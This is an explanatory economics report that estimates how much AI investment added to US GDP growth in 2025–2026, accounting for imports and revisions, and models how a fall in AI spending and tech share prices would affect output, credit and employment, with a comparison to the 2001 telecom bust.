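If computer purchases make up 1% of GDP and rise 50%, they add 0.5 percentage points to growth. Consumer spending, which is about two thirds of GDP, would add the same amount by growing 0.75%. A small category can therefore supply a large part of growth if it expands fast enough.

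Business investment in computers and related equipment rose from an annual rate of $325 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $384 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The extra $59 billion was about 0.18% of a $32 trillion economy, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of growth at an annual rate. The official contribution was lower, at 0.59 points, probably because some of the extra spending came from higher prices, which real GDP excludes.

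The national accounts have no category for AI, so economists estimate AI investment from other categories. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), uses computers and related equipment, software, data center construction and power facilities. Other economists add communications equipment or research and development.

Of these categories, computers are the easiest to attribute to AI. Companies spent around $150 billion a year on them from 2021 to 2023, so most of the increase since then probably comes from AI. Software is harder to attribute because companies were already buying more of it every year before the AI boom. Early software figures are also partly guesswork. For its first estimate of growth in early 2026, BEA projected software investment from a trend based on its own judgment.

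### Rebuilding the 48%

BEA publishes how many percentage points information-processing equipment and software add to the growth of private fixed investment, which is spending on buildings, equipment, software and homes. The table uses the figures in *Contributions to percent change in real private fixed investment*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's public database, FRED. Private fixed investment is about 18% of GDP, so multiplying these figures by 0.18 gives the contribution to GDP growth. For the first quarter of 2026, for example, the contribution is 7.77 × 0.18 = 1.40 points.

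| Quarter | GDP growth, as Wood knew it | Points added to fixed investment growth | Points added to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.4% | 2.09 | 0.38 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.5% | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.1% | 7.77 | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5% | 2.92 | 0.53 |
| Average | 2.1% | 4.20 | 0.76 |

Equipment and software added about 0.76 percentage points a year, or 36% of growth. Data center construction and power facilities added about 0.02 points each, which raised the share to 37%. Construction added so little because the buildings cost far less than the servers, and spending on buildings grew more slowly.

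Research and development could account for most of the remaining gap. It grew at an annual rate of 7.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Research is a little under 3% of GDP, so growth at that pace adds about 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth. If it grew that fast throughout Wood's period, the total would be about 1.0 point, or 47% of growth. Wood may well have included it, even though drug companies and carmakers do much of the country's research.

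He could also have started from the companies' accounts. The Overshoot, a newsletter by the economics writer Matthew Klein, calculated that the five big cloud companies' capex added about one point to the 6% growth in nominal GDP between early 2025 and early 2026. Dividing that one point by real growth of 2.1% also gives about 48%. But this would be a poor comparison, because the companies' capex includes price increases and spending abroad, which real GDP growth excludes.

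The investment figures in the table include revisions that BEA made after Wood wrote. BEA also revised its estimates of economic growth, to 2.5% for the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% for the second, according to its *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). It lowered its estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.2%, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). If BEA hardly revised its estimate for the third quarter of 2025, the economy grew by about 2.3% over Wood's four quarters. Wood's one percentage point would then be 44% of growth, and equipment and software alone would be about a third.

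### Why imported servers add nothing to GDP

GDP measures what the US produces, but investment includes equipment made abroad. BEA therefore subtracts imports to remove foreign production that it has already counted as investment or consumer spending.

Suppose US companies buy $100 billion of servers, of which $70 billion come from abroad.

| | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|
| Investment in servers | +$100 billion |
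| Imports | –$70 billion |
| Total | +$30 billion |

The $70 billion of imports is added to GDP as investment and subtracted as imports, so it leaves GDP unchanged. Only the $30 billion produced in the US adds to GDP.

If GDP rose by $200 billion that year, investment in servers would equal half of the growth, or 15% after subtracting imports.

The example may understate the problem. The World Trade Organization estimates that the US imports 70% to 90% of its computing equipment, according to the trade group CCIA. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), citing the Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh, reported that AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023.

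BEA also uses import data to estimate how much companies invest in computers. If it later finds that more servers were imported than it thought, it is likely to raise its estimates of both investment and imports, leaving GDP almost unchanged. That would increase an estimate like Wood's even though the economy had grown no faster.

### A net estimate for the same four quarters

Soto and colleagues subtract net imports of computers and parts from their four categories. The table uses the data published with *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, which end in the first quarter of 2026.

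| Quarter | GDP growth | AI investment | Net trade in computers | AI investment after imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.4% | 0.43 | –0.01 | 0.42 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.5% | 0.75 | –0.61 | 0.14 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.1% | 1.18 | –0.45 | 0.73 |

BEA's series on final sales of computers can fill most of the gap for the second quarter of 2026. It adds US purchases of computers to exports, then subtracts imports. By that measure, computers added 0.37 percentage points to GDP growth, according to FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*. Software, data centers and power together had added an average of 0.29 points in the previous three quarters. AI investment after imports therefore probably added between 0.37 points, if those other categories added nothing, and 0.66 points, if they matched that average.

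Over all four quarters, that is 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year, or 20% to 23% of growth. Using BEA's computer series for the whole period lowers the share to between 14% and 17%, because computers subtract from growth in two of the four quarters in that series.

Even these shares could be too high, because Soto and colleagues' adjustment leaves out imported chips that go into servers assembled in the US, as well as imported cooling and electrical equipment. By Waugh's count, computer hardware is only about half of AI-related imports.

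The net estimate also depends heavily on software. In the three quarters that Soto and colleagues cover, software accounted for 0.74 of the 1.29 points that remained after subtracting imports. Excluding software lowers AI investment's share of growth in those quarters to about 8%. Some of that software is certainly AI, but nobody knows how much companies would have spent on other software instead.

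### Why other estimates range from almost nothing to almost everything

The highest estimates cover the first half of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, calculated that the economy would have grown at a rate of 0.1% without information-processing equipment and software. S&P Global attributed 80% of growth in private domestic demand to data centers and related technology. Private domestic demand excludes trade, so it counts spending on imported servers in full.

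Estimates from 2026 are mostly lower. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported in August that AI could be driving about a third of growth. Torsten Slok of Apollo estimated that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*.

Some economists estimate how much larger GDP is because of AI, and they get much smaller numbers. In *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, Klein (2025) compared technology spending with its earlier trend. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the data center boom.

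| Source | Method | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Fortune | Removes equipment and software, ignores imports | First half of 2025 | Growth of 0.1% without them |
| S&P Global | Share of growth in private domestic demand | First half of 2025 | 80% |
| Klein | Spending above its 2011–2022 trend | Q2 2025 | GDP 0.2% to 0.3% larger |
| The Overshoot | Increase in five companies' capex, in dollars | Q1 2025 to Q1 2026 | About 1 of 6 points |
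| Soto and colleagues | Four lines of the accounts, minus net computer imports | Q4 2025 | 0.14 of 0.5 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Same | Q1 2026 | 0.73 of 2.1 points |
| PYMNTS | Not given | Reported August 2026 | About a third |
| Wood, in Free Press Journal | Not given | Four quarters to Q2 2026 | Nearly 48% |
| Slok, in EconoTimes | AI-related investment | Reported November 2026 | About 1.3 points |
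| Furman | Model with and without the boom | Mid-2024 to Q3 2026 | GDP 0.3% larger |

Imports explain much of the range, but the choice of period matters just as much, because the same contribution is a larger share of growth when the economy grows slowly. In the third quarter of 2025, AI investment before subtracting imports contributed 0.43 percentage points to growth of 4.4%, or 10% of the total. In the next quarter it contributed 0.75 points to growth of only 0.5%, or 150%. The share rose mainly because the rest of the economy weakened, partly due to a government shutdown that cut federal spending.

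One component's share of GDP growth can exceed 100% when other components shrink or imports rise, so these shares can't be read as portions of a whole. A figure like 48% should therefore appear with the contribution in percentage points and the growth rate.

### Growth of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026

BEA first estimated that the economy grew at a 3.4% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. On 25 November it raised the figure to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending were higher than it had thought, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

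Information-processing equipment and software added 8.21 points to the growth of fixed investment, the most in any quarter since the series began in 1947. Multiplying that by 0.18, fixed investment's share of GDP, gives about 1.5 points of GDP growth, or a third of the total.

Imports canceled out nearly all of that. Analysts at the Russian firm Euler estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth, according to the newspaper Kommersant (2026). They calculated that chips, computers, components and telecommunications equipment made up 28% of all US imports that quarter. Some buyers were probably stocking up before a 15% tariff on polysilicon products took effect on 4 December.

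The economist Menzie Chinn similarly found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that AI investment added about as much to growth as AI imports subtracted. The November revision had raised both amounts.

The true net contribution may be somewhat above zero. The economist James Hamilton pointed out in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that a large increase in inventories explained most of the pickup in growth from the second quarter. If some of those inventories were imported chips and servers waiting for installation, BEA had already subtracted them as imports but hadn't yet counted them as equipment investment.

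Consumer spending contributed 2.78 points to growth, much more than AI investment did, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate*.

With the new quarter included, Wood's estimate looks low by his own measure. Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, equipment and software added about 1.0 percentage point a year to growth, which still averaged 2.3%. Adding the same allowances as before for construction, power and research brings the total to almost 1.3 points, or 55% of growth, which matches Slok's estimate.

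With imports subtracted, however, AI investment's share of growth fell. If AI investment added nothing on balance in the third quarter, it supplied only about 13% to 17% of growth over those four quarters, compared with 20% to 23% over Wood's four quarters. Companies spent more on AI than ever, but foreign factories made more of what they bought.

### What growth would have been without AI

Neither share shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI. The accounts record what people and companies bought, but not what they would have bought otherwise. If a builder constructs a $10 million data center instead of a $10 million warehouse, AI's measured contribution rises by $10 million, but GDP doesn't change.

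Furman made this point about his own finding for the first half of 2025. He thought it was "probably not the case" that growth would have been close to zero without the boom, AI Data Analytics Network reported. He said interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and guessed that extra growth elsewhere could have made up for about half of what AI added.

In November 2026 he made a more systematic estimate by measuring how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of it went to imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for US producers.

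He then ran the Fed's model, a set of 284 equations describing households, companies, government and financial markets. In the model, people who earn money from the data center boom spend some of it, which raises GDP further. The Fed responds with higher interest rates, which reduce other borrowers' spending. The two effects roughly cancel out, so GDP ends up about 0.3% larger than it would have been without the boom, and unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower.

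Spread over a little more than two years, 0.3% is between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, or well under a tenth of total growth. Furman leaves out software, which partly explains why his result is so much lower than the net estimate from the accounts. He also leaves out any productivity gains and warns that this is just one model. A different assumption about how the Fed reacts would change the result.

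Other kinds of investment weakened during the boom. Furman's figures show that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. After adjusting for costs, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% in a year, and factory construction fell 22%. Wiseman reported that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters.

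In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), economist Dean Baker blames much of this on AI. He cites reports that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers because data centers have hired them. He adds that deportations have made the shortage worse.

AI can't have caused the whole decline. Factory construction had been unusually high because of government subsidies for chip and battery plants, and demand for offices has been weak since the pandemic. But if AI displaced even a third of the lost 0.7% of GDP, that would offset most of the 0.3% that Furman's calculation leaves for US producers. His model already accounts for displacement caused by higher interest rates, but perhaps not for displacement caused by a shortage of electricians.

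### Share prices, chip quality and AI services

Wood's estimate also leaves out effects that could make AI more important than its share of investment suggests. The largest probably comes through the stock market, because people who own shares tend to spend more when prices rise. The national accounts record this as consumer spending, not AI investment. Furman found that seven companies building AI infrastructure account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

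Including those stock gains doubles Furman's estimate to 0.6% of GDP and implies that unemployment is about 0.3 points lower. Baker also attributes the strong growth in consumer spending mainly to the stock market. The economy may therefore depend as much on investors' confidence in AI as on the building work, which would affect how it responds to a fall in AI spending.

Chip quality is harder to measure. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, cost about $25 for each trillion calculations it can perform per second. The B200, released in early 2025, cost about $15, according to data published with *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. Computing power had become about 40% cheaper. Yet Baker reports that the official price of computers and related equipment, after falling for years, rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026.

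Both can be true, because memory became much more expensive in 2026. But if BEA doesn't fully adjust for what new chips can do, it overstates price increases and understates companies' real purchases of computing equipment. Correcting the error would raise estimates like Wood's, which count investment alone. It would barely change GDP, because BEA would also have to raise its estimate of imports.

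Klein argued in 2025 that official methods probably also miss some of the investment by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Counting the missed investment would make little difference to GDP if it was spent on imported servers, but if it paid for work by US employees and suppliers, the economy was larger than reported.

An estimate based on investment also excludes what people pay to use AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI developers already produce a noticeable part of the software industry's output. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumer spending, while a law firm's is a business cost that adds to GDP only through the value of what the firm sells.

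AI could eventually matter most by making workers more productive, but Carollo and colleagues found that it has had only a small effect on productivity across the economy so far. They attribute most of the recent pickup in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI.

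## What a fall in AI spending would do to the US economy

Strategists such as Wood say the US economy depends on AI, meaning that it would slow badly if AI spending fell. On rough assumptions, a 30% cut in AI capital spending over a year and a 20% fall in technology shares would together lower US output by about 0.9%. That would slow growth sharply but probably wouldn't cause a recession on its own. Most of the damage would come from falling share prices and more expensive credit.

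### Lost investment and jobs

A 30% cut is large but plausible. In November, UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the data center capacity the US is expected to add in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

The five hyperscalers' 2026 capex probably includes $700 billion for AI, and this calculation assumes they spend 80% of that $700 billion in the US. As before, 65% buys computing equipment and 35% buys buildings and power equipment. The calculation also assumes that imports make up 80% of the computing equipment, the middle of the World Trade Organization's range, and 20% of the buildings and power equipment.

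| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| AI capex in the US | 560 |
| 30% cut | 168 |
| Lost US production of computing equipment (20% of $109 billion) | 22 |
| Lost US construction and power equipment (80% of $59 billion) | 47 |
| Total lost US output | 69 |

The $69 billion US loss is about 0.2% of GDP. Foreign suppliers, mainly in Asia, would lose the other $99 billion. With the 75% import share that Furman used, the US loss would be $42 billion. But the table leaves out CoreWeave, smaller developers and AI companies that build their own data centers. If these companies spend a third as much as the hyperscalers and cut it by the same percentage, the US loss rises from $69 billion to $92 billion, or 0.3% of GDP.

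The US produces about $200,000 of output per worker, so $69 billion of output is the work of about 345,000 people. Roughly two thirds of them work in construction, power equipment and the companies that supply those industries. Fewer than 345,000 would become unemployed, because employers often keep staff through a slowdown and other builders are short of electricians. By a common rule of thumb, the unemployment rate rises by half a percentage point for each 1% of lost output, which here means about 170,000 more people out of work.

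Growth would slow even if the companies held their spending steady. Their capital spending rose by about $327 billion in 2026, which on the same assumptions added 0.3 percentage points to growth. If it stayed at the 2026 level in 2027, builders and suppliers would be just as busy, but the spending would no longer add to growth.

### Lower share prices and consumer spending

Economists commonly estimate that households cut their yearly spending by two to four cents for each dollar they lose in the stock market.

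The Nasdaq 100 is an index of large companies, mostly in technology. 界面's *纳斯达克100指数收跌6.5%，市值蒸发2.3万亿美元，AI产业链遭重挫* (2026) reports that it lost 6.4%, or $2.3 trillion, on 5 November, so its companies had been worth about $36 trillion. A 20% fall from that level would wipe out $7.2 trillion. If US households own two thirds of the shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, they would lose $4.8 trillion. At three cents per dollar lost, they would spend $144 billion less a year. About a tenth of that would have gone to imports, so US output would fall by $130 billion, or 0.4% of GDP. That is almost twice the loss from the investment cut.

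Shares could easily fall further. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* found that AI shares cost 31 times the companies' expected yearly earnings, compared with 19 times for the wider index. If investors paid only 19 times expected earnings for AI shares, the shares would fall 39% even with no change in those earnings.

A cut in spending wouldn't hurt every technology company. Alphabet's shares fell in the autumn partly because investors worried about how it would pay for its data centers, so investors might welcome a smaller budget. Chip makers, however, would lose sales. The effect would also depend on the reason for the cut. Owners of existing data centers could charge more if local governments blocked new ones, but if customers lost interest in AI, almost all of these companies would be worth less.

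### Losses for insurers, pension funds and private lenders

Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon owe about $500 billion. If the spreads on their bonds widened by one percentage point, the bonds might lose 8% of their value on average, or $40 billion. Life insurers and pension funds that keep the bonds to maturity would still receive every payment, but funds that had to sell early would lose money.

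Defaults are more likely among weaker borrowers. Suppose Oracle, CoreWeave and smaller developers owe $300 billion between them, a fifth of that debt defaults, and lenders recover 40% of the defaulted amount. Lenders would then lose $36 billion. Many of these lenders would be private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and whose loans rarely trade, so outsiders might not learn about the losses for months.

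These two losses add up to $76 billion, or about a thirtieth of what shareholders lost on 5 November. The greater danger is that lenders respond by charging all borrowers more. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) estimates that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with generally tighter credit, would lower world growth by 0.4 percentage points. If tighter credit accounts for half of that and the US is hit about as hard as the world average, more expensive borrowing would cost the US about 0.2% of GDP.

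The Bank of England estimates that six companies (the five hyperscalers and SpaceX) have just over $4 trillion of debt, leases, guarantees and purchase commitments, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). This isn't an estimate of losses. If AI spending fell, many of these commitments would protect landlords and suppliers for a while because the companies would have to keep paying them, so a 30% cut in spending could take longer than a year.

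### The combined effect

| Channel | Main assumption | Lost US output | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers and equipment | 30% cut, 59% of it imports | $69 billion | 0.2% |
| Spending by people who lose that income | 40 cents less for each dollar lost | $28 billion | 0.1% |
| Spending by shareholders | 20% fall in the Nasdaq 100 | $130 billion | 0.4% |
| More expensive credit | Half of the IMF's estimate | $64 billion | 0.2% |
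| Total | | $291 billion | 0.9% |

A 0.9% loss of GDP would raise unemployment by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, or roughly 770,000 people. The IMF expects the US economy to grow 2.3% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), so growth would slow to about 1.4%. The IMF's forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate.

A recession would probably require a much bigger fall in share prices. If the Nasdaq 100 halved, the total loss would be about 1.5% of GDP and growth would drop to 0.8%. In its risk estimates for 2026, the IMF treated yearly US growth below 0.8% as consistent with a shallow recession.

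The table also leaves out a response from the Federal Reserve. If the Fed cut interest rates, homebuilders and other borrowers would benefit, and some of them would hire workers that data centers no longer needed. In Furman's model, which includes such a response, GDP would be only 0.6% lower without the whole AI boom and its stock market gains. The table's loss is larger partly because it leaves out the Fed's help and assumes a general rise in borrowing costs.

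### What official scenarios found

Official scenarios don't isolate a fall in AI spending. In October 2025, the IMF simulated a rise in corporate spreads of 50 basis points in advanced economies and China, and 100 in other emerging markets. US share prices also fell modestly in the simulation, partly because investors marked down AI companies. The scenario also included a rise of 100 basis points in the term premium on government debt outside China and a gradual rise in the neutral interest rate.

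Together, these changes lowered world investment by 3% and world GDP by 0.6% in 2026, and lowered US GDP by a similar amount. The 0.4% figure from January is probably smaller because it leaves out the government bond shock. When the IMF added higher tariffs, higher inflation expectations and weaker foreign demand for US assets, the loss reached 1.2% of world GDP, and the US was hit harder than China or the euro area. The IMF also modeled a better outcome, in which moderately larger benefits from AI raised world GDP by about 0.3% in 2026.

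Central banks have mostly tested whether banks could survive a general recession. MyJoyOnline reported that banks withstood the Bank of England's 2025 test, in which the UK economy shrank by 5%, unemployment doubled and house prices plunged. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 test of large US banks, unemployment rose to 10%. Both scenarios are far worse than the AI scenario above, so banks could probably absorb a fall in AI spending. But these tests don't cover the insurers, pension funds and private credit funds that hold much of the AI debt.

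Trouble could spread through lenders that regulators know less about. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November 2026, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

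### The share-price falls of October and November 2026

A fall in share prices in the autumn gave investors a partial test. The Nasdaq Composite, a broader index than the Nasdaq 100, closed at a record on 6 October. Chip makers' shares then fell on each of the next six trading days, ending with the CoreWeave sell-off on 14 October. By the evening of 4 November, the Composite was about 7% below its record.

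The next day it fell another 5.5%, to nearly 12% below the record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). 界面 reported that the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost 4.35%, its biggest one-day fall since April 2025, and that an index of chip makers lost 12%, its biggest since 2020. The Straits Times put the Nasdaq 100's loss at $2.5 trillion, slightly more than 界面's figure.

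The main trigger for the sell-off was the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections on 3 November, which made investors fear closer scrutiny of AI and delays to data centers. Voters had also backed limits on data centers, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reuters reported that investors were also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Nvidia's shares fell 9%, CoreWeave's 12%, and those of the data center developers Applied Digital and Cipher Digital more than 14% each. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt rose to a record.

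The hyperscalers kept borrowing, but more slowly. They had raised $67 billion in about a week before share prices fell. In the four weeks after, their only large sales were Alphabet's Canadian bonds and Amazon's convertible, which together raised about $17 billion. The fall in share prices may not be why borrowing slowed, since most of the companies had just raised what they needed. Its effect on their spending plans isn't clear yet, because the companies normally update their forecasts with their quarterly results, and most will next report in late January or early February.

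The rest of the financial system stayed fairly calm. The average investment-grade spread was still below 80 basis points at the end of November, and the Bank of England found that spillovers between markets had been limited. If the $2.3 trillion loss proved permanent, it would lower US output by about 0.13% on the assumptions above. But the episode is weak evidence of what a deeper slump would do, because investors were reacting to possible limits on building while customers were still buying all the computing power they could get.

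### The telecom boom and the recession of 2001

The closest precedent is the telecom boom of the late 1990s. After Congress deregulated the industry in 1996, telecom companies spent more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, on fiber-optic cable, switches and wireless networks in five years. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. New equipment also let each fiber carry far more data. By 2001, companies were using less than 5% of the fiber capacity they had built.

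Prices for that capacity collapsed, and many companies could no longer pay their lenders. Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion, in what was then the largest US bankruptcy. WorldCom had inflated its profits by recording billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as capital spending.

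The wider economy suffered much less. US GDP fell 0.3% from peak to trough, compared with 4% after the 2008 financial crisis, according to S&P Global (2025). Investment shrank, but consumer spending held up, and GDP passed its earlier peak within five quarters. Jobs took longer to recover, with unemployment rising from 4.3% in March 2001 to 6.3% in June 2003.

The AI boom now looks similar in size to the dot-com boom. In October 2025, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said AI investment had grown by less than 0.4% of GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2% for the dot-com boom between 1995 and 2000, Carrier Management (2025) reported. By the third quarter of 2026, Furman's measure, which isn't identical, had reached 1.3% of GDP.

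The biggest difference is that today's borrowers are more profitable. Many of the new telecom companies had never made a profit, and they needed rapid growth just to pay interest. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together earn more operating profit in a year than they owe in debt. *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom*, the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of an IMF article, reports that share prices are backed by stronger earnings than in the dot-com era and that US shares look much less overvalued.

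Oracle, CoreWeave and the smaller developers are more like the telecom companies, because they have borrowed against growth that hasn't happened yet. But their data centers are in demand, whereas most of the fiber those companies laid went unused.

A fall in share prices could also hurt consumers more than it did in 2001, because the US stock market is now much larger relative to the economy. The government has less room to help as well. The Fed cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% in 2001, when inflation was low and the federal budget had recently been in surplus. In late 2026, the rate was already below 4%, and both inflation and the deficit were high.

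An AI bust would also leave less behind than the telecom bust did. Other companies bought the unused fiber cheaply and used it for years, which helped make online video affordable. Buildings and power lines from the AI boom could be just as useful to later owners, but most of the money has gone into servers that may be out of date in six years.
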